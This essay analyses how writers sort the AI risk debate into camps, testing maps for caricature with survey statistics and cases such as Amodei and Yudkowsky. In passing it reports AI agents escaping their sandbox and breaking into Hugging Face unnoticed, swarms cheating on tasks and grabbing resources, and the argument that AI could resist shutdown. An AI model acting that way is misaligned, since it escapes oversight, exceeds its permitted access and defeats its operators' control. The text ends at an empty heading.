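# Sorting people into camps in the AI risk debate: the criticisms and the defences

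## What it means to sort the AI debate into camps

The debate over AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, up to the extinction of humanity, and what companies and governments should do while nobody knows the answer. Computer scientists, executives, politicians, philosophers and campaigners take part. Writers who explain the debate to newcomers often begin by dividing these people into two camps: "doomers", who fear the technology, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. Sometimes they add a cautious middle, or a group who regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity.

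Writers have sorted the AI debate into camps for almost as long as the debate has been public. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) came out a few months after the release of ChatGPT, while the industry was arguing over an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More maps of the debate followed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. The news agency AFP, in a guide published as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps". The New York Times, in an article also published as Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, wrote of "increasingly entrenched rival factions". Critics think such maps help harden the divisions. Defenders reply that the factions exist whether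 or not anyone maps them, and that newcomers need a starting point.

### What people disagree about

Much of the argument starts from how powerful AI will become, and how soon. The people who worry most tend to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though the journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term has no precise definition. Many of these people expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems write the code for better AI systems, which then write the code for still better ones.

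The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts them with the "normal technology" view of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that AI will transform society roughly as electricity or the internet did. Their view still allows for large effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had unpredictable effects on society. Some of this disagreement probably arises because people see different evidence. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), staff at the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months ahead, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot inspect.

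Whether people can control such systems is a separate question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. An optimist may hold that operators can always switch off a system that misbehaves. A pessimist will reply by citing instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. On this argument, a machine could resist being switched off without any malice, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running.

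The dispute became more topical in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal reports that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. People can agree on the facts of the incident and still disagree about what a far more capable system would do.

Participants often reduce their views on capability and control to a single number, p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field cites estimates ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. Business Standard reports that Elon Musk usually gives a figure between 10 and 20 percent, but for the chance of AI "going bad", which may not mean the same thing.

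Even when two people mean the same catastrophe, equal numbers can conceal quite different beliefs. Suppose that only superintelligence could bring the catastrophe about. Then

p(doom) = p(superintelligence arrives) × p(catastrophe, given that it arrives).

Two researchers could both report a p(doom) of 5 percent while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how hard it would be to control. One might give it a 10 percent chance of arriving this century and think that, if it does, there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The other might be certain that it will arrive and give catastrophe a 5 percent chance. Evidence that AI progress was speeding up would alarm the first far more than the second.

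People also disagree about what to do, and a person's p(doom) does not determine their answer. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that AI development should go more slowly. President Trump rejected the executives' calls for limits. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips the industry uses, argues that no company should be asking for more regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, acknowledges that the risks are rising but resists quick legislation because he thinks it could give China an advantage.

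### Camps, labels, packages and cruxes

A camp typology divides the people in a debate into a few named types, each with its own set of views. A camp is a group of people who see themselves, or whom others see, as sharing a set of views and, often, friends, funders and institutions. This definition is hard to apply because two people can share every opinion without ever having met.

A label is the short name for a camp or its members, whether they chose it or others did. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", adopted that name for themselves on Twitter in late 2022. "Doomer" more often comes from opponents. Field cites "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI official, dismisses calls for more safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

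A package is a set of opinions on separate questions that the same people tend to hold. Every typology with only a few camps depends on packages. Suppose we ask people whether superintelligence will arrive within a few decades, whether people could control it, and whether governments should slow AI down. If each answer is yes or no, eight combinations are logically possible. Anyone who sorts the debate into two camps assumes that most people hold one of two combinations, or something close to one. The other combinations are also coherent. Someone may think superintelligence is a fantasy and still want strict regulation because of biased software or lost jobs. Someone else may expect superintelligence soon and fear it, but oppose a slowdown because they think a less careful rival would get there first.

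A package of views is a worldview when shared assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence hold it together. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own position a worldview, and they warn in their guide that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. For similar reasons, they think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. If they are right, a person who disagrees with them on one question will usually disagree about what would count as evidence on the next.

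A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose a senator opposes a slowdown only because she expects China to carry on regardless. That expectation is her crux, because good evidence that Beijing would keep to an agreement would change her vote, while a lecture on alignment would not. Her colleague may oppose the same slowdown because he thinks superintelligence is impossible, so the evidence about Beijing would not change his mind. Most maps of the debate would put both senators in the same camp, and the camp's name would not show which argument might persuade either of them.

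### Positions, persons, groups and motives

Sorting the AI debate into camps requires choosing what to sort, and there are at least four options. Writers easily switch between them, often within one article.

The simplest way to sort people is by their position on a claim or policy, such as whether they support Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. This division doesn't show what else the supporters believe, whom they know or why they support the ban, and a supporter who changes her mind moves to the other group.

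Sorting people into camps puts each person under one heading, along with all their opinions and their past. This is difficult with Altman, whose stated views have changed. In 2023 he signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he told the Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that the changes from AI would be gradual and manageable, and in September 2026 he wanted a slower pace. A classification based on his views in any one of those years would have needed revising later.

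Organised groups are different again, because they consist partly of money, meetings and friendships. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen counts people as a tribe only if they share infrastructure such as annual events, funding sources and online forums. He therefore leaves out the normal-technology view, which has many readers but, so far, nobody hosting conferences or lobbying politicians on its behalf. The AI safety community has forums and a major funder, but its members disagree bitterly over whether Anthropic is the careful company that might avert disaster or a hypocrite building the thing it warns about.

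Finally, one can sort people by their motives for saying what they say. When AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear, in Axios' words, "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". A critic who calls the warning marketing has classified the speaker but hasn't yet addressed whether the warning is true.

The 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* mixes beliefs with motives when it sorts people into camps. It begins with people who fear far-future risks and people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes today, then turns to people motivated by business revenue or national security. One executive could fit all of these descriptions, so they cannot define separate factions without further evidence that the fearful and the profit-seeking are different people.

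### Five maps of the same debate

Five maps of the AI debate from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how they draw the camps. AFP's journalists name three camps, the doomers, the accelerationists and those who proceed with caution, and place well-known people and companies in them. The New York Times sorts executives under four headings (slow down, shifted, in the middle, speed up) and politicians under two, by whether they want to regulate. Justen describes four currently active tribes: AI safety, a left-leaning coalition against AI that he calls "Bluesky AI", the "Tech Right" and the MAGA base. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of correlated answers, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided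 only the AI safety community, into a camp A that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a camp B that does not want to race at all.

The maps have between two and six categories, and even the two maps with two categories have almost nothing in common. Field sorted anonymous answers, so no public figure appears on that map. Tegmark sorted strategies, the New York Times sorted people, and Justen sorted groups backed by institutions. AFP's journalists sorted people and companies together, and brought in motive by writing that the accelerationists "also make their fortunes" on the technology's success.

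Different classifications can put the same person in opposing camps. AFP's map presents Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry, and the New York Times lists him under "slow down", but Tegmark puts him in camp A, among those who would race to superintelligence. Timing explains part of the difference, because Tegmark wrote before Amodei called for a slowdown. The rest depends on whom he is compared with, since the head of Anthropic looks like a doomer beside a venture capitalist who wants no regulation and like a racer beside a campaigner who wants nobody to build superintelligence.

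Tegmark's division is basically between two strategies, but it can easily be read as a division between two groups of people. A commenter on his post objected that people who advocate incompatible strategies need not form two groups "in other important senses". The commenter saw confused humans in a complicated field, any of whom might still change their minds. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, another writer treated the strategies as groups, as the commenter had feared. This writer concluded "with dismay" that the bulk of the movement belonged in camp A, on the wrong side of history, and no longer identified with the movement. Perhaps most of the movement's money and influence does favour that strategy, but showing this would take evidence about the movement, which a distinction between two strategies doesn't provide.

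Any map of camps therefore raises three questions, and a map can do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether the map is accurate. One way it can fail is through caricature, which means describing a type in a way that is false of many of the people placed in it, usually because the mapmaker drew it from the most extreme members. The second is how the map affects the people on it. It may encourage tribal sorting, in which people line up their opinions, friends and loyalties with one group until disagreement becomes a contest between groups. It may also lead to reification, in which people treat a loose grouping as real and fixed and so help to make it one. The third is whether the map is useful, to whom, and for what. A reporter with an hour to prepare for an interview may need a quite different map from a negotiator looking for terms that both sides could sign, and the negotiator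 may do better with none.

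## When a camp description becomes a caricature

A map of camps is accurate only if it describes the members of each camp correctly. The sentence "Doomers think that powerful AI would wipe out humanity" is true of some people whom journalists call doomers and false of others, so it looks like a caricature. But a writer could also offer it as a simplification or a deliberately artificial model, and a reader could absorb it as a stereotype. These four kinds of description can fail in different ways.

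### Simplifications, stereotypes and ideal types

A simplification is incomplete but true. For example, "Dario Amodei has warned that AI could do catastrophic harm" omits nearly everything Amodei thinks about AI, but a reader who later learns the rest won't have to correct anything they learned from that sentence.

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are typically like, which people apply to individuals they know little else about. Stereotypes can be accurate, but they tend to err in a particular direction. In *Stereotypes* (2016), the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues argued that people give too much weight to the traits that distinguish a group, even when few of its members have them. They measured how representative a trait is with a ratio:

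representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of everyone else with the trait.

About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, compared with about 1 percent of people worldwide. Red hair therefore comes to mind when people think of the Irish, even though most of them don't have it.

The same thing can happen with camps in the AI debate. Suppose that 20 percent of the researchers who fear an AI catastrophe want a worldwide halt, and only 1 percent of other researchers do. If the two groups are the same size, guessing that a researcher who wants a halt fears catastrophe will be right about 95 percent of the time. But guessing that a researcher who fears catastrophe wants a halt will be wrong 80 percent of the time.

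The German sociologist Max Weber described the ideal type in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. To build one, a scholar selects some features of a phenomenon, exaggerates them and combines them into a consistent model. One of Weber's examples was the economy of the medieval town. "Ideal" here refers to ideas and doesn't mean that the model is desirable. Weber thought the pure model existed nowhere in reality. A historian compares an actual town with the model to work out where the town differs from it, and why.

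An ideal-type doomer would believe that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody can control it and that governments must stop it. A writer who used this model as Weber intended would then explain where Amodei departs from it. Critics could not reasonably object that no living person fits the model, because the writer never claimed that anyone did.

A caricature exaggerates selected features, as an ideal type does, but the writer presents it as a description of real people, many of whom it doesn't fit. The same wording can be either one, depending on whether the writer compares people with the model or assumes that they match it.

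### Three tests

One way to check a camp description, called the spread test, is to look at how much the people it covers differ from each other. Some variation is normal. It becomes a problem when members of one camp disagree with each other more than they disagree with members of another camp, on a question where readers would expect camp membership to predict people's views.

The extremes test is whether a writer based the description on the group's most radical member, or on the one with the most quotable opinions. If so, the description attributes views to everyone else in the group that they may never have held.

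The recognition test checks whether people would accept the description as an account of what they think. Taken alone, it is the weakest of the three, because people may reject an accurate description that embarrasses them or accept a false one that flatters them. An investor may dislike hearing that his fund profits from light regulation, even if it is true. A denial is more convincing when the person has written something that contradicts the description.

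### Amodei and Yudkowsky under one heading

AFP's guide, which eNCA published on 15 September 2026, names five people under the heading "The doomers": Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Amodei and Yudkowsky are the hardest pair to group under one label, because Amodei's company builds some of the most powerful models in the world and Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building them.

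People placed in opposing camps can agree on a good deal. Amodei said on CNN in September 2026 that he agreed "much more than I disagree" with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Coxon had warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei and Yudkowsky also both take the July breach of Hugging Face very seriously and emphasise similar details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and took "self-sacrificial action".

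They disagree about whether careful developers can make such systems safe. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "anyone" means that a conscientious company would do no better than a reckless one. Amodei believes nearly the opposite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He told CNN that he disliked putting a fixed probability on catastrophe because that made the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice".

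This dispute stems from a disagreement about how much an abstract argument can prove. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei criticised the pessimists for treating a "vague conceptual argument" about incentives as definitive proof that AI will destroy humanity. He thought their argument tacitly assumed that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models behave in more complicated ways. According to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, he was optimistic that a mixture of measures could deal with the risk of AI acting on its own, including training models to behave well, studying their inner workings and imposing rules on the whole industry.

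Yudkowsky replied that his argument had never assumed a single goal. Writers on the subject often imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips, he said, because one goal is easier to explain than a hundred. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would produce the same result, because power and resources would help it get all of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and calls Amodei's version a strawman. On this point Amodei's description of the pessimists fails the recognition test. AFP's journalists chose Amodei to represent the industry's doomers, but here he caricatured someone more pessimistic than he is.

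AFP's five doomers differ most over what to do, and three of them disagreed about the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tegmark organised it through his institute. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that he hadn't signed it because six months was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

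By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI development to go more slowly. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position therefore depends on the belief that AI can be built safely, which Yudkowsky has spent much of his career trying to persuade people to abandon.

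Other worried people hold positions between them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China, whereas he reads Amodei as thinking a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland differs from Amodei in wanting a pause, and from Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, which called for a moratorium, in setting a condition for ending it.

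On policy, AFP's "doomers" fail the spread test, because in September 2026 Amodei's position was much closer to Altman's than to Yudkowsky's. The guide puts Sam Altman of OpenAI in a separate, cautious middle, along with Google and Microsoft. But three days before it appeared, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Altman had agreed and promised to match Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, and that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed the proposal for independent auditors.

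The other side of AFP's map has a similar problem, because it groups people who object for different reasons. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, objects that safety rules would burden small companies that can't absorb the cost. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the warnings of existential danger are overblown. Either could be right even if the other were wrong. If LeCun changed his mind about the danger, he might want strict rules, but Tan's point about small companies would still need an answer.

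AFP's guide does better on the extremes test. It describes Amodei, Tegmark and Yudkowsky separately and doesn't attribute Yudkowsky's certainty to Amodei. But its section on accelerationists is headed "Build, build, build" and opens by describing them as "diametrically opposed" to the doomers, so a reader will reasonably conclude that doomers don't want to build. The guide mentions that Anthropic releases cutting-edge technology, but only to explain why critics call Amodei a hypocrite. Critics may have other grounds for the charge, but his published position is consistent on this point, since he has argued throughout that his company should build AI carefully.

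Amodei doesn't accept the label either. He complains in his September essay that critics accuse him of "doomerism", and his January essay lists "avoid doomerism" among the rules for discussing AI risk sensibly. He defined the word partly as believing that doom is inevitable, which isn't quite true even of Yudkowsky, whose prediction depends on somebody building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues marked their book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies because they needed "all hands on deck". They would have had little reason to do this if they thought nothing could prevent the catastrophe.

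Writers can also lead with the extreme version of a view and then correct it. Pinker, a psychologist who has long doubted such forecasts, opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and drones kill the few survivors. *AI 2027* has another ending, in which humanity slows down and survives, and Pinker makes clear that he is quoting the "race" ending. He soon adds that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which means Alexander thinks humanity is more likely to survive than not. Readers who stop after the first paragraph will miss the numbers that correct the impression it leaves.

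### What the normal-technology view claims

AFP's heading makes Amodei sound more alarmed than he is, whereas many readers take Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to be saying that nothing much is happening. Interest in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect its effects on society to arrive gradually even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly, so the quality of a new model shouldn't change whether people agree with them.

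They describe several steps between an invention and its effects. Developers first improve a model's capabilities and then build products with it. Users have to learn what the products are good for, and then organisations and laws have to adapt, which may take much longer. The authors think most of AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, so governments and companies can influence the outcome at many points after a laboratory has trained a model. They also distinguish between how many people can use a feature and how many do. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using one on any given day.

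Narayanan and Kapoor are not indifferent to AI's effects. They think their forecasts of its effect on jobs are towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. Because they expect AI's effects on society to be unpredictable, they want institutions that can adapt quickly. They write that their view could be considered sceptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble".

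That overstates it a little, because they are sceptics about superintelligence. They think the idea is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, although they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. It is therefore fair to call them sceptics about superintelligence, but false to say that they doubt AI's importance.

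"AI as Normal Technology" makes one case about the economy and another about safety. The two rest on mostly separate arguments, and its authors say that a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. The economic case seems to have resonated most, including with people in charge of AI strategy at ordinary companies. A company strategist who expects AI to spread slowly may have no opinion on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to infer from the label "normal technology" that she considers AI easy to control.

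The authors are partly responsible for the confusion. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology" in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal their opposition to people who treat AI as an exception to all previous technology. Such a short title can easily mislead readers about what the authors believe, even if it makes clear what they oppose.

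Misreading can also happen when no extreme member is to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that human evolution had never favoured the best possible forecasters, so there was no reason to think that people had reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human ability depends mainly on tools and knowledge, and will rise as the tools improve. Alexander had responded to their prediction without taking in this premise, and they considered his reply a good-faith effort that had talked past them.

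### How people misjudge the other side

The best-known study of such errors, *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018) by the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood, asked Americans to estimate what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party. On average, respondents thought that 32 percent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true figure was about 6 percent. They thought that 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was about 2 percent. Respondents misjudged both parties, but they made larger errors about the one they opposed.

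In further experiments, Ahler and Sood tested whether respondents were merely expressing hostility, were bad with percentages or didn't know how common each group was in the whole population. None of these explained the errors. Respondents who misjudged the other party's make-up more badly also tended to think its supporters more extreme. After learning the true figures, partisans saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less socially distant from them.

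Part of these errors may have little to do with politics. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (2018), by the psychologist David Landy and colleagues, argues that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones across many subjects. When people estimate 38 percent and the true value is 2 percent, the error may therefore reflect both a stereotype about rich Republicans and an ordinary difficulty in judging small proportions.

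More in Common's study *The Perception Gap* (2019) is closer to the AI debate because it asked about opinions. Democrats and Republicans each estimated that about 55 percent of the other side held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30 percent. People who followed the news most of the time were less accurate than people who followed it only now and then. This correlation doesn't prove that the news misled anyone, but it should worry anybody who hopes that journalists' descriptions of the AI camps will correct readers' impressions.

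These findings apply better to people who read about the AI debate than to those who take part in it. A newspaper reader who has heard of five doomers is much like a Republican who knows Democrats mainly from television. Both must imagine the rest of the group, and distinctive traits come to mind most easily. Experts can read each other's work, and many have met, so they should be less surprised by the spread of opinion. The exchange about paperclips suggests that familiarity doesn't always help, although one quarrel is too little evidence to tell how common such errors are.

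In the party studies, researchers could ask people whether they were Democrats and then count how many belonged to a union. No equivalent list of doomers exists, so the share of doomers who want to halt AI depends on who decides which people count. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking AI experts for their own views and for their estimates of other experts' answers. Comparing the two would show whether experts exaggerate the extremes as voters do, without anyone having to define a camp in advance.

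### When leaving things out makes a description false

A defender of camp maps can reply that every summary loses detail. AFP's guide covers more than a dozen people in a few hundred words, and no guide of that length could explain what Amodei thinks about monomaniacal goals. The grouping also reflects a real disagreement, since Amodei and Yudkowsky both believe that AI could kill everyone and LeCun doesn't. A reader who wants to know which prominent people take extinction seriously will get a mostly correct answer from AFP's map.

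This is a good defence of many omissions, but not all. A summary becomes false when a reasonable reader would draw a wrong conclusion from it about many of the people it describes. The test is whether telling her what was left out would make her withdraw a conclusion or only add to what she knows. Finding out that Amodei trained as a biologist would only add to what she knows, but if she had concluded from AFP's headings that he wants to stop AI development, she would have to withdraw that conclusion on reading that he considers stopping undesirable.

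Generic statements make such false conclusions more likely. "Doomers want to halt AI" doesn't specify how many of them do, and a writer who knows of several exceptions may still feel that it is roughly true. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found that people will accept a generic statement about an invented species, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", when only some lorches have them. But people who are told the same statement tend to assume that nearly all lorches do. A writer can therefore mean "some", as most careful writers probably do, and leave readers believing "almost all".

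A short addition is often enough to correct a caricature. AFP's journalists could have kept their three groups, and even their headings, and added one sentence saying that the doomers disagree about whether anyone should build the technology at all.

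## Whether views on AI risk really come in packages

Sorting people into camps can describe every famous person fairly and still mislead readers about everyone else. Readers who learn that a researcher fears extinction from AI will probably guess that she also expects superintelligence soon, distrusts the big companies and wants development to slow down. Some of these opinions are correlated, but that doesn't necessarily mean people fall into separate camps.

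### Clusters, scales and how to tell them apart

Suppose researchers who expect AI systems to resist shutdown also tend to expect a catastrophe. At least three kinds of population could produce this pattern.

The researchers might form distinct clusters, with nearly all of them close to one of two profiles: worried on every question or relaxed on every question. Two camps would then describe them well.

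People might instead differ by degrees along one continuous scale of worry about AI risk, with most somewhere in the middle, as with height. Anyone dividing them into camps would have to decide where to draw the line, and the people just on either side of it would have almost identical opinions.

Researchers might instead differ on several independent scales. How powerful a researcher expects AI to become might affect her answers about jobs and catastrophe, while her trust in governments affects her answers about licences and treaties. Answers would then correlate within each set of questions but not between the sets. Sorting people into two camps would leave out those who expect very powerful AI but don't trust governments to regulate it.

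A table of correlations is enough to identify several independent scales, but not to distinguish clusters from a single scale. To see why, suppose that each answer depends on one hidden variable, s, plus some noise:

answer to question j = typical answer + b_j × s + noise.

Here b_j is the strength of the connection between question j and the hidden variable. If the noise in different answers is unrelated, the covariance between the answers to questions j and k, from which statisticians calculate the correlation, is

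covariance = b_j × b_k × variance of s.

This holds whether s is a degree of worry, which can take any value, or membership in one of two camps. A population with camps can therefore have exactly the same correlations as one without.

Statisticians count the scales with factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of hidden variables that can reproduce the correlations. They need each person's full set of answers to find out whether there are camps. They can fit a latent class model, in which people belong to a few groups, and a model in which people vary along a scale, then compare the fits with a penalty for complexity. They can also check whether people's overall scores form two humps, but this misses many real groups, because two equally large, bell-shaped groups merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Running a clustering program such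 as k-means isn't enough, because it returns two groups whenever a researcher asks for two, even if the data form a single cloud.

### What Field's survey can show

Of the surveys of AI experts, Field's, published in February 2025, comes closest to testing for camps. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the main ones to produce the statements.

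In Field's survey, respondents who agreed with one of three statements tended to agree with the other two: that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off AIs that misbehave, and that claims of catastrophic risk are generally overstated. These respondents also tended to want artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research, to arrive sooner. Respondents who believed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field called these two sets of beliefs the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives and described them as distinct worldviews.

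He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least .25 and statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 111 respondents, a correlation of about .19 is already significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the links. But a correlation of .25 is weak, because one opinion then accounts for only about 6 percent (.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Some of his links may be much stronger, but his diagram shows only the five of the nine statements with the strongest correlations.

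Field reported no formal test of whether the experts themselves fell into clusters. His diagram groups statements, and the two groups may simply describe opposite ends of one scale. A person who thinks others overstate the catastrophic risks will naturally be less inclined to think researchers should be concerned about them.

His totals suggest that many experts combined the two perspectives. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, one of the main beliefs of the uncontrollable-agent perspective. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, one of the main beliefs of the controllable-tool perspective. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because an engineer may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want her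 colleagues to study it.

The answers also vary too little for the experts to be split into two strongly opposed camps. On the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, the average answer was 3.06 and the standard deviation was 1.07. If half of the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been about 2. If half had answered "agree" and half "disagree", it would have been about 1, but a single cluster around "neutral" could give the same figure. We would need the individual answers to distinguish between these two cases.

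The survey included very few safety researchers. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference, but seven people, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general believe.

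The professions differed less on other questions. Every group leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with averages from 3.71 in industry to 4.71 among safety researchers. Only 17 percent of all respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry, who might be stereotyped as impatient, disagreed most strongly.

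Field acknowledges that people with an interest in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He also derived all nine statements from objections to AI safety, so he mostly measured how strongly people object to it, and he didn't ask about rivalry with China, copyright or military uses of AI. The survey therefore can't show whether someone's view of extinction predicts their views on more distant subjects. One partial exception is the statement that some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. About 57 percent agreed, and answers to it barely correlated with answers to the other statements.

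### From correlations to people

Even genuine correlations can leave most people outside the packages. The following illustration is a calculation and uses no survey data. It assumes that opinions are jointly normal, which means roughly that they follow bell curves and that correlations fully describe how they are related. It also splits people at the median on each question, so that half are on the worried side and half on the relaxed side. If two opinions have a correlation of r, the probability that a person is on the same side on both is

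P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With no correlation between answers to the two questions, 50 percent of people are on the same side on both. The share rises to 58 percent when the correlation is .25 and 67 percent when it is .5. For the share to reach 90 percent, the correlation would have to be about .95.

The more opinions are counted, the fewer people hold the whole package. Suppose that five opinions all have a correlation of .5 with each other. Each opinion is then the sum of two equally variable parts, a general leaning that affects all five and a separate consideration that affects only one. If worry counts as positive, a person is on the worried side of every question when her leaning outweighs the most reassuring of her five considerations. This happens when her leaning, with its sign reversed, is the lowest of the six numbers. All six come independently from the same bell curve, so each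 is equally likely to be the lowest, and the probability is one in six. The probability that she is relaxed on every question is also one in six, so only a third of people are on the same side of all five.

| Correlation between every pair of opinions | Same side on two questions | Same side on three | Same side on five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| .25 | 58% | 37% | 18% |
| .5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

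With a correlation of .5, complete packages are about five times as common as they would be by chance, but two-thirds of people still don't hold one. About 17 percent of people hold each of the two complete packages, and an average of about 2 percent hold each of the 30 mixed combinations of five answers. A pollster who listed the most common combinations would therefore put two camps at the top, even though the calculation assumed a single continuous scale with most people near the middle.

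### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

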